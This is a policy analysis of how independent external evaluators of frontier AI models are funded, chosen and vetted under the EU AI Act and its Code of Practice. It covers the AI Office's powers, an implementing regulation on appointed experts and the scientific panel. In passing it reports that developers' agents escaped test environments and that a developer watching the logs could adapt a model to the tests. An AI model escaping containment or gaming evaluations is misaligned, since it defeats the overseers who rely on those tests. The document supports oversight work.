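Several researchers think the programme falls short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations,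 and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Von Arx's comparison with real employees seems fair. The rule is particularly awkward after the October dismissals, because an employee with a serious concern may not want to raise it with an outsider if OpenAI must hear about the contact first.

Goodfire is the least obviously independent of the four. The company studies models' internal workings, and the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that could one day sell itself to its client has a reason to stay on good terms. The Code's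 definition covers only present dependence, so a possible future sale wouldn't count.

OpenAI's protocols do include cooling-off periods, which the definition leaves out, as well as disclosure of conflicts.

### A common fund for evaluators

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay for evaluations through a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what a large American company pays its financial auditors.

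An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would set minimum qualifications, approve evaluation methods and rotate evaluators who work with only one company. Evaluators would have a protected channel for reporting interference. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several large developers founded, could organise the first contributions.

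The plan resembles Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, but it could start without legislation because the first contributions would be voluntary. It is also compatible with the Code, which lets a developer accept an evaluator chosen by someone else. Others have supported parts of the idea. Anthropic favors pooled funding in the long term, and AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, has suggested a rule under which companies "can pay but not select" their auditors.

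Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that competitors who pool money may face antitrust objections, which is partly why they want an independent administrator. A bigger weakness is that developers could stop contributing to the fund. If the administrator kept appointing evaluators who embarrassed the same companies, those companies could leave, and the administrator would know this when making the next appointment. Depending on all the developers together is probably better for evaluators than depending on one, because no single developer could end an evaluator's income, but only compulsory contributions would remove the threat of withdrawal.

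The formula could also be unfair. A company that builds its own data centres has high capital spending, while one that rents the same computing power records much of the cost as an operating expense. Two developers with equally dangerous models might therefore pay very different amounts. Basing the contribution on total computing spending would fix this, but companies would have to disclose figures they prefer to keep secret.

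METR's fundraising also raises doubt about the need for a fund. Koivula and Tlaie described philanthropy as unpredictable and insufficient, but a year later METR had raised commitments larger than the most they proposed that any one company contribute in a year. A fund would still help evaluators that are less well known or work on less fashionable risks, because donors are unlikely to support every evaluator so generously and their interests may change.

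Anthropic's control over access and publication was a bigger problem than money in METR's work there. METR takes no payment from the company, but Anthropic decides which systems METR's staff can see and can remove evidence from their reports. A common fund for paying evaluators would leave both powers with developers unless the developers who contribute also had to accept standard terms on access and publication.

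## How the AI Office checks a developer's choice of evaluator

No public authority accredits or approves the evaluators that developers appoint under the Code. The AI Office is working on a system for scoring them, but for now it learns about an evaluator mainly from the developer that chose it. If the Office doubts the choice, it can question the developer, demand documents, run its own tests on the model, require changes and, in the end, fine the developer, but the Act gives it no powers over the evaluator.

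### From the Model Report to a formal request

Suppose a developer's Model Report names a testing firm that earns 35% of its income from that developer. The report covers the firm's expertise and security and attaches its findings, but the developer doesn't have to disclose the 35% in it. An official reading the report would have no particular reason to ask about the firm's income.

An official who has doubts about a developer's choice of evaluator could first raise them informally, in one of the technical compliance dialogues that the European Commission expected to intensify after August 2026. These dialogues let a developer explain an unusual arrangement before anybody accuses it of a breach, but the developer can also decline to answer. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that larger developers had been hesitant to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies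 to be more active on compliance*).

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can formally require a developer to provide the documents it must draw up under the Act, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. That phrase seems wide enough to cover the evaluator's contract, its invoices and the emails about its draft report. The Commission must set a deadline in its request and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer remains responsible for the reply even if its lawyers write it.

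### Testing the model again and requiring changes

If the AI Office lacks enough information to judge compliance, it can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board. Article 92 also allows such an evaluation when the office is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel.

Until August 2026, the Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that OpenAI had offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not led to access. The Commission can now compel access. It is also building its own secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely on developers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

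An Article 92 evaluation examines the model, not the people who tested it before, so it can show that an outside test was poor without showing that the evaluator lacked independence. For example, the Commission's testers might find that a model can take over a practice network after the developer's outside evaluator reported that it couldn't. The evaluator may have been lenient, but it may also have had too little time or used weak methods.

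The Commission can then require the developer to act. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows it to request measures:

- to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representatives of foreign developers;
- to reduce a systemic risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it;
- to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

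This list omits Article 55, which contains the duty to evaluate systemic-risk models, so the Commission has no clear power to make a developer replace an evaluator with which it had overly close ties. The Commission could require better documentation of the outside tests, because the technical documentation under Article 53 includes evaluation results. In theory, it could also recall the model. A Commission spokesman raised that possibility on 11 September, when a journalist asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But recalling a widely used model over an evaluator's conflict of interest would be hard to defend as proportionate.

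A negotiated solution is more realistic. If a developer offers commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this procedure to EU competition law. The developer in the example could offer to have another firm repeat the test. Strictly, Article 93 refers to commitments to mitigate a risk, which testing doesn't do, but a developer is unlikely to object to a commitment it proposed.

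### Fines

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion by Christoph's estimate. He gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for developers that ignore a request for information or refuse access to a model. Article 101 makes no such distinction. The same 3% ceiling applies to infringing the Act, failing to answer a request or answering it misleadingly, ignoring a required measure, and refusing access. In each case the developer must have acted intentionally or negligently.

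Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. In urgent cases, if there appears to be an infringement and a risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures even before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. An evaluator's dependence on one client would hardly justify such measures, but a developer's release of a dangerous model with almost no testing might. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if its decision rested on incomplete or misleading information, for example because the developer concealed payments to its evaluator.

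### Whether the Act requires outside evaluation

The Commission can fine a developer for breaching the Act, but the Code is not part of the Act. A developer that appoints an evaluator that is not independent, or appoints none, therefore risks a fine for that choice only if it has also breached the Act.

Article 55 requires developers to evaluate systemic-risk models with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model do harmful things. The article doesn't mention outside evaluators. Recital 114 mentions them only as an alternative to internal testing, "as appropriate". Annex XI, which lists what developers must document, refers to "internal and/or external" adversarial testing.

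Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, gave a different account on 9 November 2026. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she told journalists in Lisbon that the Act requires developers of very capable models to have external experts test those models.

The text better supports the narrower reading, that the Act requires evaluation but lets developers do it themselves. Where the legislators wanted a third party, as for some biometric systems, they put that requirement in an article and described the procedure. Virkkunen may have been summarising the Code, which does contain a third-party requirement. Her answer doesn't bind the EU Court of Justice, which ultimately decides what the Act means.

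A reasonable argument still supports her reading. If the leading developers all use outside testers for their flagship models, an evaluation by the developer's staff alone may no longer reflect the state of the art. The words "as appropriate" also suggest that internal testing is sometimes not enough. This argument would make outside testing compulsory only for some models, which fits her reference to very capable ones. Its weakness is that Article 55 applies "state of the art" to protocols and tools, so the phrase describes how to test a model, not who should test it.

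The difference matters most to a company like Meta, which hasn't signed the Code. On the narrower reading, Meta can test a model with its own staff as long as it can show that the evaluation was good enough, and any outsiders it uses don't have to meet the Code's definition of independence. On Virkkunen's reading, releasing a very capable model without outside testing would break the law. Because the Act doesn't define independence, the Commission would then have to decide how independent Meta's testers must be. The Code's glossary would be the obvious guide, but Meta could object that it never agreed to the Code.

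According to Christoph's summary of the Commission's guidelines, developers that have not signed the code, such as Meta, should expect more requests for information than signatories and should provide more detail.

Under the narrower reading, a signatory that skips a required outside test breaks a commitment but not necessarily the law. It loses its most convenient evidence of compliance and has to convince the AI Office in some other way. Its commitments under the code still have some legal weight, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider them when setting a fine.

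This uncertainty doesn't protect a developer that misleads the Commission about an evaluator, because giving misleading information in reply to a request is itself punishable. The developer in the example can admit that it provides 35% of the firm's income and argue about what "dependence" means, but if it conceals the payments, it risks a fine even if the Act never required an outside evaluator.

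### The requests of August and November 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in the week of 24 August 2026. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August, and Virkkunen announced them as that week's news in an interview published the same day. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, gives the most precise date, Monday 24 August, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, possibly from a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen that AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

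The number of companies that had to answer questions about evaluators is less certain. The widely reported figure of more than 30 seems to refer mainly to the requests about copyright and training data. Virkkunen confirmed only that some developers of the most advanced models had received the safety questions. She told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. A company that received no request may therefore have answered the same questions informally.

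Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers gave outside evaluators and how they took outside safety recommendations into account. It also asked how they protected their models from theft and monitored them after release.

The question about recommendations is useful because a developer can accept every minor suggestion, reject every suggestion that would delay a release, and still describe its evaluation as thorough. Comparing what several evaluators recommended with what the developer did would show this pattern better than a single Model Report. The answers could also reveal differences between developers, such as one giving an evaluator two weeks and another giving the same evaluator six.

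None of the published accounts mentions a question about who funds the evaluators or what other business they have with the developer. The questionnaires may include one, but the Commission hasn't released them. Virkkunen mentioned access and influence, and a developer could give good answers on both while using a firm that depends on it financially.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which may have made them look optional. Mondaq explains that companies don't have to answer simple requests about AI systems, although a misleading answer can lead to a fine. But under Article 91, which governs models, the developer must supply the information. In practice the Commission may be more patient. Euractiv describes a procedure in which a developer that doesn't answer gets a second request before it risks a fine.

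On Friday 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments, including how many there had been and which had happened in Europe. By 9 November, the companies had replied and the Office was analysing their answers, ECO reports. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. Although this follow-up concerned incidents rather than the choice of evaluators, it shows why the Office can't rely entirely on developers' reports.

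Virkkunen told the scientific panel in October that independent organisations testing models had also lost control of agents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This gives the Office a reason to check evaluators' security as carefully as their independence.

The same report describes a request for information from the Commission, although it calls this an investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI. In November, Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as a possible next step. Punto Informatico also quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the Act's rules while a model was being tested, unless the model escaped and affected the EU market. If the Commission keeps to that view, it will normally examine a developer's choice of evaluator only after the model has gone on sale, when it is too late to appoint a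 better one for that release.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any conclusions about evaluators based on these replies, opened proceedings over a developer's choice of evaluator, or fined anyone for it.

### Finding out who pays an evaluator

Even a developer that answers every question honestly may not know enough to show that its evaluator is independent, because its accounts record what it paid the evaluator but not the evaluator's total income. For example, €700,000 in fees last year would be 35% of the evaluator's income if it earned €2 million, but 3.5% if it earned €20 million.

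| What the AI Office might ask | What the developer can answer |
|---|---|
| How much it paid the evaluator, including grants and free credits | Fully, from its own records |
| Whether the contract lets it edit the findings or cancel over a bad result | Fully |
| Whether the evaluator's staff used to work for it or still have shares due from it | Mostly, if it knows who did the work |
| What share of the evaluator's income it provides | Only if the evaluator discloses its total income |
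| Whether the evaluator gets money from the developer's rivals, investors or founders | Usually not, unless the evaluator discloses it |

Public records fill some of the gaps. American non-profits must publish tax returns that show their total income, but they can usually withhold donors' names. Small companies in many EU countries can publish abridged accounts that leave out their turnover, and an evaluator who works alone may publish nothing.

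The AI Office can ask an evaluator for its accounts, but Article 91 doesn't oblige the evaluator to hand them over. The Office could instead ask the developer how it checked that the evaluator was independent. A developer that never asked about the evaluator's other income would have a weak answer, since the Code requires evaluators to have suitable conflict-of-interest policies. The simplest solution is a clause in the evaluation contract under which the evaluator discloses its major sources of income and lets the developer share this information with the Office. An evaluator might reasonably refuse to show its client list to a customer, but it could then send the details directly to the Office.

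The Office has stronger powers over AI systems than over models. For the systems it supervises, it can inspect a company's premises and interview people subject to the investigation, according to Mondaq. Articles 91 to 93 contain no matching power for models. The Office might be able to question a company's staff about a chatbot but have to rely on written questions about the model underneath it.

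People who work for an evaluator or a developer could report what the paperwork omits. The Office's whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models, including contractors, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A tester could use it to report a manager who softened a finding to keep a client. But if only six people worked on the evaluation, the details of an anonymous report could still identify her.

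The separate complaints tool is of little use here because it excludes the duties on models in Articles 53 to 55. Companies that build products on somebody else's model can use their own complaints channel to ask the Office to look into the model's developer, but they are unlikely to know much about the developer's evaluators. A rival testing firm, or a researcher whom a developer refused access, might know more but has no dedicated channel.

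### Staff and expertise

The AI Office had more than 140 staff before its enforcement powers began, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. At the end of July 2026, AP reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but did not specify how many would work on safety.

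Even with some of those recruits, the unit would have fewer than the 100 staff that the chairs of the Code's safety chapter wanted. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office also needs 53 more full-time posts for its new responsibility for AI systems, according to a Council of the EU paper.

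If each of the 5 to 15 companies that the chairs had in mind released a model every two months, the Office could receive between 30 and 90 Model Reports a year, some with several evaluators. The real number is probably towards the lower end, since smaller companies release less often. Even so, about 40 people can't investigate an evaluator's finances every time its name appears when they must also follow up incidents, answer developers' questions and prepare their own tests.

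The AI Office may not need to check a developer's choice of evaluator from scratch for each Model Report. A small group of organisations does much of the outside testing, so the Office could check each of them once a year and use the result for every model they test. That would take far less work, and developers would know in advance whether the Office had concerns about an evaluator. The planned scoring system could be used for these checks if evaluators have to disclose their income to get a score.

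The work would also need both technical and financial skills. A cybersecurity specialist can tell whether two weeks was long enough for a test of hacking ability, but may not notice that a foundation's grant comes from a developer's founder. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the appointment of the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. He and the scientific panel can help judge whether an evaluation was sound, but the Office still needs someone to read the evaluator's accounts. It could borrow a few of the Commission's accountants and competition lawyers, who trace such financial links in other cases.

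## Experts appointed by the Commission

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced any appointments, so there is no record yet of how the rules work in practice.

### The independence condition in the Act

The Commission can evaluate a model when it lacks the information to judge compliance or wants to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, any expert it appoints must meet the criteria that Article 68(2) sets for members of the scientific panel. The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) restates these as expertise in AI, independence from "any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models", and an ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

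"Any provider" covers far more than the few companies that build systemic-risk models. The maker of a CV-sorting tool is a provider, and a university that puts its own chatbot into service probably is too. An expert who advises the toolmaker has no obvious reason to misjudge whether Google's latest model could help someone build a weapon, unless the tool runs on Google's model. Article 68 doesn't specify how strong a tie to a provider must be before an expert stops being independent.

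Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755 provides some of the missing detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, it entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

### What the Commission must weigh

Article 3 of the regulation, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July, lists what it must take into account when it assesses an expert's independence:

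- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources;
- any earlier appointment to evaluate models for the Commission;
- contracts with the developer under examination, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation.

No item on this list automatically excludes an expert. An official who finds a recent contract with a provider has to consider how it affects the expert's independence, but can still appoint the expert. However, the independence condition in Article 68(2) is mandatory, so the Commission can't appoint an expert whose contract makes them dependent on a provider, however useful they would be.

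A ban on recent contracts would have been impractical. The regulation refers to contracts, not payments, so it also covers unpaid access agreements and confidentiality agreements, and almost every experienced evaluator will have signed one of these in the past year. Under such a ban, a university group that gets free access to a model under Measure 3.5 of the Code would become ineligible to work for the Commission, even though that access gives it the experience the Commission needs.

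The second item is puzzling, since working for the Commission doesn't make an expert dependent on a developer. The concern may be that an expert who has tested one company's model knows secrets that would interest the next company, or that repeated appointments make an expert dependent on the Commission. The regulation doesn't indicate whether an earlier appointment counts for or against an expert.

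Each expert must also make a declaration of interest covering any interest that could compromise their independence, or that people could reasonably think does, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The declaration should therefore reveal shares, research grants and a spouse's job at OpenAI, none of which appears by name in the list above.

The expert must remain independent throughout the appointment, but the regulation has no rule about whom they work for afterwards. They may have examined the model's parameters and must keep what they learned secret, but they could join the developer immediately after the evaluation without having to tell anyone. By contrast, outside lawyers and technical experts who see the Commission's unredacted file on a developer's behalf must tell the Commission if they go to work for that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's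 end.

### A contract that ended eight months ago

Suppose the Commission wants to know whether a developer's model can carry out a cyberattack without human help. The best candidate is a testing firm with twelve staff. The firm tested a rival developer's model for €400,000, under a contract that ended eight months ago.

The contract falls within the 12 months, so the Commission must consider it. The danger is that the firm hopes for more work from the rival and knows that a harsh report on a competitor would not hurt its chances. To judge how serious this is, the Commission would want to know what share of the firm's income the €400,000 made up, whether the firm and the rival are discussing another contract, and whether the same people would do both jobs.

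If the contract brought in a tenth of the firm's income and no further work is planned, the Commission could reasonably appoint the firm, on condition that it takes nothing from the rival until the evaluation is over. If the contract brought in half and the firm is negotiating a renewal, the firm would probably fail the Act's own condition. These facts matter more than the number of months since the contract ended. Even if it had ended fourteen months ago, the Commission could still consider it because of the words "at least".

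The same rule would apply if the firm had worked for the developer now under examination. The Commission should then worry that the firm would be lenient. If the firm had tested an earlier version of the same model, it would also be reluctant to find a problem it had missed the first time.

### When a developer objects

The developer in the example may send the Commission "reasoned observations" arguing that the firm doesn't meet the Act's criteria. The draft regulation did not include this right. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for computer and internet companies, reasonably asked for it because a developer may know about an expert's ties to competitors, or about an old lawsuit, when the Commission does not.

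A developer's objection doesn't suspend the evaluation, and it is a ground for ending the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. A complaint about a contract that the Commission has already weighed would be unlikely to meet that standard, but evidence that the rival had secretly promised the firm more work might. The high bar is sensible because a developer could otherwise delay any evaluation by objecting to one expert after another.

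The Commission may also end an appointment if a material change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information. Neither ground covers a tie that the expert concealed from the start, because such a tie is not a change in circumstances. Only the developer has a formal right to object. It would be keen to prove a tie to a rival, but has every reason to keep quiet about a tie to itself. The Commission could presumably still remove the expert for never having met the Act's condition.

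Uuk's (2026) *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, proposed a rule that would have closed the gap by obliging the Commission to dismiss an expert who failed to disclose a material conflict of interest.

### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published its draft on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The table compares the final rules with the draft as described by the commenters and by PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

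| | March draft | July regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts to consider | With "the provider", over the previous 12 months | With the developer under examination or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months |
| Earlier appointments by the Commission | Not on the list | On the list |
| Declaration of interest | No requirement | Compulsory |
| Developer's objections | No formal right | Reasoned observations |
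| Open selection | An "open and transparent" procedure | A call for expression of interest, with an optional standing list |

Most of these changes made the rules stricter. In the example, it would have been unclear under the draft whether the firm's contract with the rival counted.

CCIA Europe asked, without success, that no expert be allowed to evaluate the models of several competitors. It argued that trade secrets could leak between companies and that experts with the same habits could miss the same problems. But an expert who has tested three companies' models can recognise an unusual result in a fourth, and the Commission could hardly reserve an expert for each company when so few are available. An expert's earlier appointments are now at least a factor.

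The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Response to the European Commission Consultation on the Draft Implementing Regulation* (2026) pointed out that the draft covered independence in some detail but had no specific criteria for competence. It suggested guidance to ensure that some experts have strong statistical skills. The final regulation has no specific competence criteria either, though the Commission can include them in its calls.

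### How the Commission can find experts

Article 4 gives the Commission three ways to engage experts. It can publish a call for expression of interest, keep the successful applicants on a standing list, and appoint people from that list without a new procedure. It can also buy an evaluation through public procurement or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

A standing list would let the Commission check experts' finances before it needs their help, which matters if a model is already on sale and may be dangerous. The Commission would still have to repeat the check before each evaluation, because an expert who was independent when listed may since have signed a contract with an AI provider.

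CCIA Europe opposed direct appointments from the panel. It argued that the Act doesn't task the panel with evaluating models, but this objection is weak because Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to appoint experts from the panel. Its concern about impartiality is better founded. One of the panel's jobs is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, and an alert can lead to an evaluation. A member who voted for the alert could then be appointed to test whether it was right.

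The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires the Commission to ask whether appointing a panel member as an evaluator would harm the member's current work for the panel. If so, the member gives up the panel task and keeps the evaluation. The regulation doesn't address cases where earlier panel work makes someone a poor choice as evaluator. An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel's members, so after an alert the Commission would do better to appoint a member who voted against it, or someone from outside the panel.

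### The scientific panel

The Commission accepted applications from June to September 2025 and appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel has 60 members, the maximum, who serve renewable two-year terms. A page on the panel, last updated in November, lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. According to the European Commission, most members work at universities, and the rest work at organisations linked to the public sector, independent research groups or civil society. Ten belong to the European research network ELLIS (2026).

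No country may have more than three members on the panel, and at least four-fifths of members must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Eleven of the current 60 come from elsewhere, one below the limit. The quota makes the panel representative of Europe but restricts the Commission's quickest source of evaluators. The Record reports, citing the Commission's plans, that most outside evaluators in the field are based outside the EU. The other two routes in Article 4 have no nationality quota.

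Panel members may not have a job or contract with a provider "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The call for applications omitted that qualification, so, read literally, it would have excluded anyone with a paid ChatGPT subscription, which is a contract with a provider.

Applicants had to declare the following:

- jobs, consultancy and unpaid posts in the past five years;
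- roles in an organisation's decisions, or on its scientific advisory body, in the past five years;
- research support in the past five years, for themselves or for the research organisation they belong to;
- current investments of more than €10,000 in one company, or with at least 5% of the votes;
- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect;
- expert testimony and advocacy in the panel's field;
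- relevant interests of a spouse or partner, children and parents.

The Commission's staff decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the applicant or keep a panel member away from particular meetings, tasks and votes. Members must update their declarations when circumstances change, and the Commission must publish them. The regulation on appointed experts doesn't require publication, so outsiders may not be able to examine the interests of a firm that wins a tender.

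The case of panel member Marius Hobbhahn shows why recusal is useful. He co-founded Apollo Research, which began an embedded assessment at OpenAI in November. The agreement is between Apollo and OpenAI, and panel members serve in a personal capacity, so it isn't clear that the ban on contracts applies to him. His knowledge of how models deceive evaluators is valuable when the panel discusses other companies, but appointing him to evaluate an OpenAI model for the Commission would be much harder to defend.

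CCIA Europe also wanted appointed experts to be independent of the Commission and the AI Board, but the final regulation doesn't require this. The panel's list includes Alessandro Abate, who is now also the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. This causes no difficulty for most advisory work, but if the Commission is considering a fine, a developer could fairly complain that an evaluation by the Office's own adviser isn't an outside opinion.

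### Access to the model and the dispute over logs

Experts need adequate access to the model as well as independence to evaluate it properly. When the Commission demands access, it must specify the means, conditions and deadline in its decision. Access can extend to the source code, model parameters, hosting infrastructure and everything the developer's employees can see. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so that a developer can't technically comply by providing a connection too slow for thousands of test runs.

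The draft alarmed much of the industry. BSA (2026), which represents software companies, warned that developers may have no legal right to let the Commission into a cloud provider's data centre. CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to prefer an ordinary online interface and treat deeper access as a last resort. The final text keeps the long list but adds that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so testing whether a model spreads election propaganda wouldn't normally justify demanding the model's parameters.

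The Commission can also make the developer disable any logs that would record the evaluation, as far as this is necessary to protect its integrity and confidentiality. Uuk supported this power because a developer that could watch the tests could adapt the model to them. Two objections deserve an answer:

- CCIA Europe argued that developers need logs to detect intruders, and that the Act itself requires them to protect systemic-risk models against cyberattacks.
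- The Actuarial Association of Europe argued that inspectors usually want an audit trail, and that without one the Commission might struggle to prove how it reached its findings.

The Commission can meet the second objection by keeping its own log. The first is harder to meet, because a developer that can't see who is using its most sensitive systems can't tell whether that person is an appointed expert or a thief. CCIA Europe suggests running the evaluation in a controlled environment instead, which seems better than switching off logs on the developer's main systems. The enclave that AVERI and Google tried in August 2026 is an early example.

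### Tenders so far

The Commission has already hired outsiders to help it prepare evaluations. Its call for technical assistance on AI safety, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, has six lots, five of them on particular systemic risks, and links the work to the AI Office's monitoring and evaluation powers. According to *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the tender was worth about €9 million, including €2 million for cyberattacks and €1.8 million each for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

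A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes the work as threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models. The group includes SaferAI, GovAI and SecureBio, which published its own announcement in February (SecureBio, 2026). The consultancy Technopolis Group has a contract covering sociotechnical risks (*AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office*, 2026).

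These contracts came before the implementing regulation, and winning one doesn't make an organisation an appointed expert under Article 92. A contractor that only designs a test for the AI Office doesn't have to meet the Act's independence condition, but it must do so if the Commission then asks it to run the test on a particular company's model as part of a formal evaluation.

SecureBio could soon raise this question, since it is also reviewing part of a risk report for Anthropic. If the Commission wanted SecureBio to evaluate an Anthropic model, it would have to weigh that work and would probably be wiser to ask another member of the group. FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave sits on the scientific panel, so the same people may advise the Office, build its tests and be candidates to run them.

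### The Commission's own testing facilities

The Commission also wants more capacity of its own, and in July 2026 it announced a call to set up an EU evaluation capacity that should be operational in 2027 and will cover cybersecurity. The European Commission (2026) expects this capacity to support the AI Office's regulatory work by "strengthening third-party assessment". The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's research centre will build a separate secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity. The AI Office will also join an evaluation network that the UK's AI Security Institute coordinates.

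It is not yet clear who will run the new capacity. If Commission staff run it, the Office will depend less on outside experts and their contracts. If an outside group wins the call and also sells tests to developers, the Commission will have to vet that group as it would any other expert, but with fewer alternatives if the group proves unsuitable.

Testing facilities don't guarantee access to a model. EFE's *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas* reported on 7 July that Anthropic had authorised ENISA to use its Mythos model in early June, but that the agency had still not tested it because they were negotiating the conditions. The US government had also temporarily barred Anthropic from giving the model to foreigners. Since August the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access. But if the US government imposed such a ban again, an American developer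 would have to break either US or EU law, and an independent expert in Brussels would have no access to the model.

### Would stricter rules leave too few experts?

The Commission's criteria are looser than those of some other EU bodies. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and that its rules also cover unpaid advice. The European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare five years of interests. Both agencies publish the declarations.

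But medicine has far more specialists to choose from. Uuk accepts that strict criteria could exclude too many AI evaluators and proposes introducing the rules in stages:

| | Until 2 August 2028 | After 2 August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Current ties to a developer of general-purpose models | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Conflicts of interest from the previous 12 months | No restriction | Automatic exclusion, whichever developer is involved |
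| Ties from 12 to 36 months earlier | No restriction | A factor, if they are to the developer under evaluation |
| New ties in the 12 months after the appointment | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Under this plan, the firm in the example could work for the Commission in 2027, but not in 2029 if its contract with the rival amounted to a conflict of interest.

The first stage seems too lenient, because an engineer who had just left a developer could evaluate safeguards she had helped build. For now, it is better to weigh recent ties case by case, as the Commission does, because it can then reject the engineer without rejecting the firm.

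The shortage is also less serious for the Commission than for developers. Developers need evaluators for each new flagship model, while the Commission will formally evaluate only the few models that worry it and can use its own staff for part of the work. A dozen trustworthy experts might be enough for the first few years. Uuk suggests enlarging the pool through training, dedicated funding for independent evaluators and a public register of those who have worked with the AI Office.

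Case-by-case judgement could still shrink the pool of experts if officials become too cautious. An official who appoints an expert with an awkward contract may face an objection from the developer's lawyers, but risks nothing by rejecting that expert. If the Commission published every appointed expert's declaration and briefly explained why it accepted any recent ties, later applicants could see what ties it allows.

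A limit on later jobs is harder to design. Uuk's 12-month ban on joining any developer of general-purpose models would deter many good candidates, because these companies are the field's main employers and an evaluation may last only a few weeks. A ban on joining only the company whose model the expert tested would remove the most obvious temptation and leave the expert free to work for the others.
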